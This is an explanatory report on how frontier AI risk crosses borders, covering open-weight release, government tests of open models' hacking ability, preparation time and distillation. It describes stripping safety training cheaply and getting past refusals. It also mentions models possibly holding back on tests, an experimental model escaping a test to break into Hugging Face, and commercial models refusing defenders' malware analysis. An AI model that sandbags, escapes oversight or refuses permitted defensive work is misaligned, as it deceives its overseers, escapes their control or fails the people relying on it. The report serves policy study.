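# How risk from frontier AI crosses borders, and the case for assessing it internationally

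## How AI capabilities built in one country can create risk in another

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, analyse documents, hold conversations and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. People in almost every country use them, but they can also harm people who have never used them. For instance, a criminal on one continent could use a model to break into a hospital's computers on another. Governments and researchers disagree about who should assess these dangers and whose losses the assessment should count.

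The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, defines frontier AI by what the models can do. It sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power because the frontier shifts as the technology improves. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may look ordinary today, but it can still do everything it could do then.

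Developers release models in two main ways. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output, and if a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify them. The term is narrower than "open source", since developers usually keep the training data and training code private. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that these users interact with a hidden procedure, which may include several models and steps that process text before it enters a model and after it comes out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, stresses that a company can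 open a closed model later but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

Many safeguards against misuse sit in that hidden procedure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the ones that developers of closed models rely on: training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of rules on acceptable use. Classifiers and enforcement run alongside the model, so they do not come with downloaded weights. Trained refusals do, but they are easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. In another experiment it describes, a team stripped protections from a closed model through the developer's own customisation service. Closed models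 therefore have this weakness too, although a developer can shut such a service down.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw the ability out, rather than what it does in ordinary use. CyberGym, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from a panel that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, says the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. A high score shows that the ability exists, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill, the testers may have used weak methods, or the model may have recognised the test and held back, a possibility the panel takes seriously.

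### The European Union's definitions

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the businesses that build on a model.

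Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if technical evaluation finds that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, at 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, Colossus would reach the threshold in about 14 hours, though real training runs fall well short of the peak. The Commission can change the threshold as hardware and methods improve. Developers of models in this class take on risk management duties.

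Two details in the wording of the EU AI Act matter for countries outside Europe. First, the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so an ability can drop out of the definition when newer models overtake it, even if more people have it by then and it is doing more damage. The computing threshold is a fixed number and does not have this problem. Second, the Act measures systemic risk by its effect on the Union market, so an attack that paralysed ports in East Africa would count only to the extent that it affected Europe. Legislatures normally write laws this way, but it leaves harm outside Europe for others to address.

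### Capability, access and defence

The risk that a model poses to a given country has three components:

- capability, or what the model can do;
- access, or who can get hold of it, and with which safeguards still working;
- defence, or how well the people exposed can prevent an attack or accident, withstand it and recover.

Tse and colleagues use a similar scheme with four parts (deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability and societal resilience). The first two together cover roughly what "access" covers here. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should treat warning signs in capability tests more conservatively, because the same dangerous ability is more likely to be misused in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

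In a hypothetical example, a country of five million people has no AI company, and its hospitals keep patient records in software that hospitals all over the world use. In March, a company abroad finishes a closed model that can find and exploit flaws in that software, and sells access to customers it monitors. In October, a company in a third country publishes the weights of a model that is just as good at the task, so anyone with enough computing power can run it unmonitored. The hospitals are now in more danger than they were in February, although nothing has changed in their own country. The risk grew because a model capable of attacking their software was built abroad, and then many more people gained access to that capability.

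The small country's parliament can order hospitals to update their software, pay for an emergency response team and prosecute any attackers it catches, but these measures are all defensive. It can ban both models at home, but the attacker may be in another country, and parliament can't make either company test a model more carefully or release it later. A bloc as rich as the EU can do more because foreign companies want to sell there and will accept conditions. Most countries don't have that leverage. The small country could have used the time between March and October, an interval that researchers have begun to measure for hacking ability, but only if somebody had told it in March that the interval had begun.

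### How few places build frontier models

The United Nations panel reports that, in 2025, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was in the rest of the world. It also reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, those in China 35 and those everywhere else 13, so the two leading countries produced almost nine in ten. Private firms accounted for 91% of notable models, and the panel observes that many decisions about safeguards, access and release are therefore made inside companies.

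Both measures are less precise than they look. The computing shares come from Pilz and colleagues, whose data run to March 2025 and cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they think the distribution is broadly representative. They also warn that a system's users may be in a different country from the system itself, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely.

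The model counts come from a database that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical significance or citations. The panel cites Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) for its figures, but the report itself lists 50 models for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, from a snapshot taken in February 2026. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so a later count may explain the difference. A model whose authors work in several countries can also be counted more than once. None of this changes the overall pattern of concentration, which a count of "notable" models probably understates at the very top of the field. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone contributed 42 of the models.

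### The argument for international assessment

The case for assessing frontier AI across borders runs as follows.

1. Frontier capabilities arise in a few places.
2. They spread to other countries, or act on them from a distance.
3. The harm they do depends on conditions in the place where it lands.
4. The developer country has weak reasons to count harm abroad, and the affected country lacks the information to count it for itself.

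Some assessments therefore have to examine harm across countries, using developers' knowledge of their models and exposed countries' knowledge of their own circumstances.

A model can easily spread to other countries if its weights are free to download. A closed model can also cause harm abroad, even if its weights never leave the country where it was built, because its user and the user's victim may both be elsewhere. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) defines cross-border AI harm as harm whose impact, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state, which covers both cases. Tran's examples include ChatGPT falsely linking an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal and, at the most severe end, attacks that would overwhelm any single government.

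Harm depends on local conditions, and language is the clearest example. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. A scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, and a tester in California could easily miss it. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also considers poorer countries more vulnerable to misuse because they have less capacity to resist it and recover.

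The claim about weak reasons rests on the idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no part in the decision that causes it. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river. The owner pays for labour and materials but not for the fish that die downstream, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner bore the full cost. Within one country, the government can tax the pollution or let the fishermen sue. When the river crosses a border, the fishermen have no vote in the country upstream and often can't find a court that will hear their case.

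The same reasoning applies to the release of a model. Suppose a release would bring its home country benefits worth 10 and harm worth 4, on any scale, and would do harm worth 9 abroad. A government that counts only domestic effects would see a gain of 6 and allow the release, but the world would lose 3. Benefits cross borders too. If the same model also brought benefits worth 8 abroad, the world would gain 5, and the government would have been right by luck. A government could also block a model that carries a small net risk at home but would do a great deal of good elsewhere. A purely national calculation leaves out both benefits and harms abroad, so it should not be expected to give the right answer except by accident. The externality argument does not show that companies release too much, because the omitted effects can favor either release or restriction.

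Liability law works poorly when harm from AI crosses borders. Tran describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local firm may have to answer for it in a local court, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also responsible. States have written liability conventions to deal with a comparable problem in nuclear accidents, but they have no equivalent for AI.

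There is stronger evidence that affected countries know too little about the risk than that developer countries are indifferent to it. Even governments with expert staff mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations panel, and most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models at all. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 countries and found that most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

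The argument's premises show that nobody is counting all the harm, but its conclusion also depends on whether an international body could count it and whether a government or company would behave differently after reading the result, which the premises don't establish.

### Rival conclusions

Someone can accept most of these premises and still think that national testing is enough. The developer country has legal power over the company, security-cleared staff who can handle dangerous findings, and the easiest access to the engineers. It is also among the most exposed countries, because it has more computers to attack than almost any other, so the dangers that worry its own testers will usually be the ones that threaten people abroad. When testers find a fault in a closed model and the company fixes it, users everywhere get the fix. An international body would have to win the same access from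 companies and governments that have strong reasons to keep secrets, and it might take months to answer a question that needs an answer in days. On this view, the indifference in the fourth premise matters little in practice, because harm at home is a good enough guide to harm abroad.

Other proposals would control access to models directly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers tie each release to concrete, testable safety criteria and withhold any model that cannot meet them. A developer that starts with restricted access can widen it later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. Restricting access also protects countries that cannot assess models themselves, because an attacker needs access to a model to use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while Nvidia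 and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, favour open ones.

Advocates of open release say that it makes everyone safer, and their case is strongest on defence. As Tse and colleagues describe it, defenders can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own machines to find flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few foreign suppliers. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and many more people can look for faults. Local developers can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. The United Nations panel adds that sensitive data can stay in the country and that no foreign producer can revoke access. On this view, the hospitals in the invented example could also use the model published in October to defend themselves, and a restriction that kept it from attackers would have kept it from them too. The American government's telecommunications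 agency, the NTIA, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and to act as they improved.

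## Open-weight models: how soon hacking ability becomes freely available

The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. In the hospital example, it was seven months. Most estimates of the lag for hacking in 2026 fall between four and seven months. The best-documented estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government.

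AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open and closed models on the same hacking tests. It measures each open model's lag as the time between its release and that of the closed model whose results it matched. The open models were GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Both developers are Chinese.

Seventy of the tests were short tasks on particular skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in programs, working out what compiled software does, attacking websites and breaking weak encryption. AISI grades them by the experience a person would normally need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten.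 Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four difficulty levels. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests, so the lag had narrowed. One possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

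AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Its overall result matched that of the older Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had itself been behind the frontier in hacking.

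The open models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI calculated these figures from developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra runs would help only with steps the model sometimes gets right.

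AISI says it probably underestimates the open models slightly because it did not tune its methods to them. It puts less weight on the network results because they come from fewer tests, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan. The study covers only hacking. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

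### The joint test of Kimi K3

A partial answer came within weeks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI tested the model with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the American government. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

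One of their tests, ExploitBench, starts from 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack a computer. It earns partial credit for reaching the flawed code and crashing it, more for reading and writing memory at will, and the most for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

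Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest at the highest level of the test, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the strongest models achieved on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

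On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The test also had no defenders, did not penalise models for setting off alarms, and included an attack route that its designers had deliberately built in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

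### CAISI's scale

To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI puts them all on one scale. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method, item response theory, which comes from the design of examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The method assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

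The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are then e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference/400).

Suppose one model solves a task 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher has ten times the odds, 10 to 4, and solves it about 71% of the time. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by √10, or about 3.2, which raises the success rate to about 44%. If the weaker model solves a task only 1% of the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 9% of the time.

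The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, so a model that is better at one kind of task should be better at all of them. Real models don't always fit this pattern. Kimi K3's position is also less certain than the others' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

An open model's lag is the time since closed models had the score it has now. A constant lag can hide a growing difference in ability. If closed models gain 50 points a month, a lag of five months is a difference of 250 points. If they speed up to 100 points a month and the lag stays at five months, the difference doubles to 500 points. Defenders need the lag to know when today's best hacking ability will be freely available, but comparing the strength of two models requires the difference in points.

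### Why the same model can be four or seven months behind

GLM-5.2 had two lags in AISI's study because long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model succeeds at each step of an attack 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, and that the steps are independent. The two look almost the same on a single step, but over 32 steps the first finishes 52% of its attacks and the second 19%. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests a deeper cause in *Import AI 465*. He suspects that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than the best closed ones.

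The measured lag also depends on release dates. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, so falling slightly short of the newer model can add almost three months to an open model's lag. The lag also varies with the abilities compared. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, but that its overall ability was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months.

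Some measures give a lag outside the range of four to seven months. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones" in April, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, a lag of three months if one success in ten counts. On CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% in August and beat Anthropic's closed model Fable 5, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By that test alone, there was no lag. But in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

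### Estimates from August to December 2026

GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a developer can close part of the gap. It came two months after GLM-5.2, and Z.AI built it on the same base model, changing only the later stages of training. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation.

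On Epoch AI's index, which combines several hacking tests, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anthropic's researchers found a shorter gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, which the researchers had first seen Mythos Preview do about five months before. They compared a type of ability rather than scores, and Anthropic competes with Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.3.

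In its newest estimate, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), AISI reports that the lag has "broadly held" since July. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, a difference of one could easily be chance, so the result supports only rough equality.

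| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model or date it matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
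| GLM-5.3 | index of hacking tests | closed frontier 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | three new networks | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months to launch, 5 to weights | AISI |

By then, the best closed models had improved further. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. But a week earlier, AISI had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. If the lag holds at four to seven months, open-weight models will be able to do the same sometime in 2027.

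None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against extending its results to other abilities. When CAISI asked sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI was testing safeguards, so it recorded whether and how fully the model answered without checking whether the answers were right. Estimating the lag in biology would require testing the model's biological knowledge and abilities.

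### From lag to preparation time

Defenders can't use the whole lag. Someone first has to test the new closed model and find out what it can attack, and at the other end, a finished repair takes time to reach the computers that need it. Preparation time is what remains:

preparation time = lag − time to test the model − time to install repairs.

Suppose that testing takes 30 days and that a repair takes 45 days to reach every hospital in a country. With a lag of seven months, or 210 days, defenders have 135 days to find flaws and write repairs. With a lag of four months, or 120 days, they have 45. A 43% shorter lag therefore cuts their preparation time by two thirds, so the disagreement between two tests of GLM-5.2 matters a great deal. If the hospitals need 100 days to install a repair, the shorter lag leaves them ten days short even if somebody writes the repair on the day testing ends.

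How much of this lag a country can use to prepare also depends on when it learns of the danger. If it learns only when the weights are released, it has no time to prepare, however long the lag was. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding these vulnerabilities early helps people elsewhere only if the fixes reach them.

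A published security fix can help attackers because it shows where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes to the source code before it ships them to users. For each of the six versions Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when the version came out, and the model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

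Those figures understate how hard the experiment was. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000, mostly on building a realistic test environment and on early trials. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. A similar effort against Chrome failed. Still, both browsers now release updates every week, and an attacker with this method would need less than two days. Once a model this capable is freely available, users have to install each fix faster than an attacker can learn from it, and preparation before the model's release does not remove that problem.

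### What a release makes permanent

Once people have copied a model's weights, its developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, and AISI stresses that this loss of control is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* adds that licences are a weak substitute for these controls. It gives the example of Chinese military researchers, who allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence forbade military use.

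Trained refusals remain in the weights, but CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much they depend on the wording of a request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added a publicly known trick for bypassing refusals. But it never refused to work on ten exploits from ExploitBench, which CAISI presented as technical tasks. Users can also accidentally weaken refusals by retraining a model for a harmless purpose.

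Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but the Firefox experiment supports the finding about GLM-5.3, since Ament and colleagues encountered no refusals from any company that hosted the model.

A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous has a reason to wait, because an unnecessary month's delay deprives the public of a month of benefits, while a release can't be undone. But a release may be less harmful than its permanence suggests. If another company would have published an equally capable model three months later, the first release brings the danger forward by only three months. However, every developer can make this argument about the others, which lets the least cautious one determine how soon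 they all release.

### The case for publishing weights

Developers' loss of control over open weights also brings benefits, such as privacy and independence from suppliers. AISI relies on access to weights for some of its safety research.

Defenders sometimes need an open model because closed ones refuse their requests. This summer an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. During Hugging Face's investigation, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall also quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who says that some companies give special access to researchers working on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Companies could fix this by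 giving access to more vetted researchers, but a researcher in a country where the company does no vetting would still depend on open models.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) argues that people have exaggerated the danger. In early October, he wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of much change. He added that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden leap in risk. After a wave of serious flaws and attacks later in October, he wrote that he still largely held this view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

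Lambert is right that forecasts of disaster should be checked against events. But the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are poor evidence of what a leak in April would have done. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, and in April software still contained the flaws they went on to find. The calm may be partly a result of that lag, which would be a reason to value preparation time.

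### Does restriction move risk or reduce it?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would achieve much. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall. He argues that once capable models are freely available from somewhere, limits on American companies won't stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies.

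*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a similar argument from the perspective of poorer countries. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so adapting someone else's weights is one of the few ways they can have their own AI. If rich countries restrict those weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, which would move the risk to places where nobody can see it.

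Gomes supports this with two kinds of evidence. American export controls on chips led to smuggling, including one network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors in less than a year. And in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

Both examples show that people evade restrictions when a substitute exists. An employee who can't use one chatbot at work can open another, and a smuggled processor works as well as a legal one. But if nobody has published a model that can attack a well-defended network, a criminal who wants the weights of one would have to steal them or build an equivalent. Restricting frontier models can therefore reduce risk until a comparable open model is released. Gomes's argument is much stronger for abilities that are already widely available, because restricting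 those mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules.

The models that Gomes has in mind for poorer countries are small enough to run on ordinary servers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so few hospitals or ministries could run it themselves. Limiting only the largest open-weight models would therefore harm these countries less than limiting all of them, although the countries could no longer rent one of the largest from a supplier of their choice. Developers also use large models to train smaller ones, so the size threshold would need regular review.

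Gomes accepts that the weights which give a country independence also let people remove safeguards. He wants to govern open weights through chips that can prove what is running on them and an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He acknowledges that most chips in use today lack such features, so this would not help with models that are already out. *Beyond the Binary* recommends a quicker option, which is to publish models in stages. That would only partly answer Stoica's question, because one developer that declines to wait can end the delay for everyone.

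### The debate in China

Chinese companies built all the open-weight models in these tests, so the developers whose choice matters most are in China. Chinese open-weight models also made up seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

Shen (2026) wrote in the *South China Morning Post* in July that security conflicts with China's innovation strategy, in which open weights have been crucial to competing with the United States. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that as open models approach the hacking and biological risks of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and decide they are too dangerous to release, especially openly.

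Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a licence that permits almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of hacking. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.AI defended publication by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. They also quoted the view that Chinese practice in managing the risks of open weights was "becoming more sophisticated".

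The delay was a real change in practice, but two weeks is short. It would let browser makers release an update or two, while the hospitals in the illustration needed 45 days just to install a repair. Such a short delay also fits poorly with Tse and colleagues' advice that developers treat warning signs in open-weight models with extra caution. Hacking ability that grows faster than its developer expected is such a sign.

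Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous by removing hacking material from its training data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits unusually frank for a product launch. This approach has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because switching off refusals doesn't restore a missing skill. But the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's December tests and refused none of the tasks. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much ability the company removed without testing a version trained with the hacking material. Someone with enough computing power and hacking data could also try to train the ability back in.

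Witzke's reasoning implies that if Beijing does restrict open weights, it will do so because of danger to China. Other countries can test the models, but their results tend to come late. AISI and CAISI published theirs on Kimi K3 only four days before the weights were due. The news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) that Japan's AI safety institute published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's. The weights had been public for about two months by then.

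## Distillation and other ways that know-how crosses borders

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, so only the answers cross the border, whereas publishing weights moves the finished model. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute of 2026 is about developers who allegedly distilled a competitor's model against its terms of use.

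### From answers to a trained model

The developer first writes thousands of prompts in an area where it wants the student to improve, such as programming, and collects the teacher's answers. Many prompts ask for the reasoning as well as the result, because a worked solution gives the student more to learn from. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high grades, so a strong model that grades reliably is useful even if nobody copies its text.

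Next, the developer throws out wrong or repetitive answers and puts the rest into a standard format. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. It describes a small case from 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay for a difficult answer once and keep using it.

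The last step is training. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a standard objective, which fits on one line:

L(θ) = (1 − α) · E[−log q_θ(y | x)] + α · E[log p(ŷ | x) − log q_θ(ŷ | x)]

- L is the loss, which training makes as small as possible.
- θ stands for the student's weights.
- x is a prompt, y is the reference answer in the training data, and ŷ is an answer that the teacher produces.
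- q_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student gives answer y to prompt x, and p is the same probability for the teacher.
- E means the average over the training examples.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher gets. Budathoki and colleagues chose 0.5.

The first term of the formula is small when the student gives the reference answers high probability. The second term is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Customers of a closed model usually see its text but not its probabilities, so they set α to zero and use the teacher's answers as y. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 0.2, the loss on that word is 1.61, and it falls to 0.22 once training has raised the probability to 0.8.

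*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 reasoning model, shows how much ability this can pass on. DeepSeek trained a smaller Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it solved only 47.0%.

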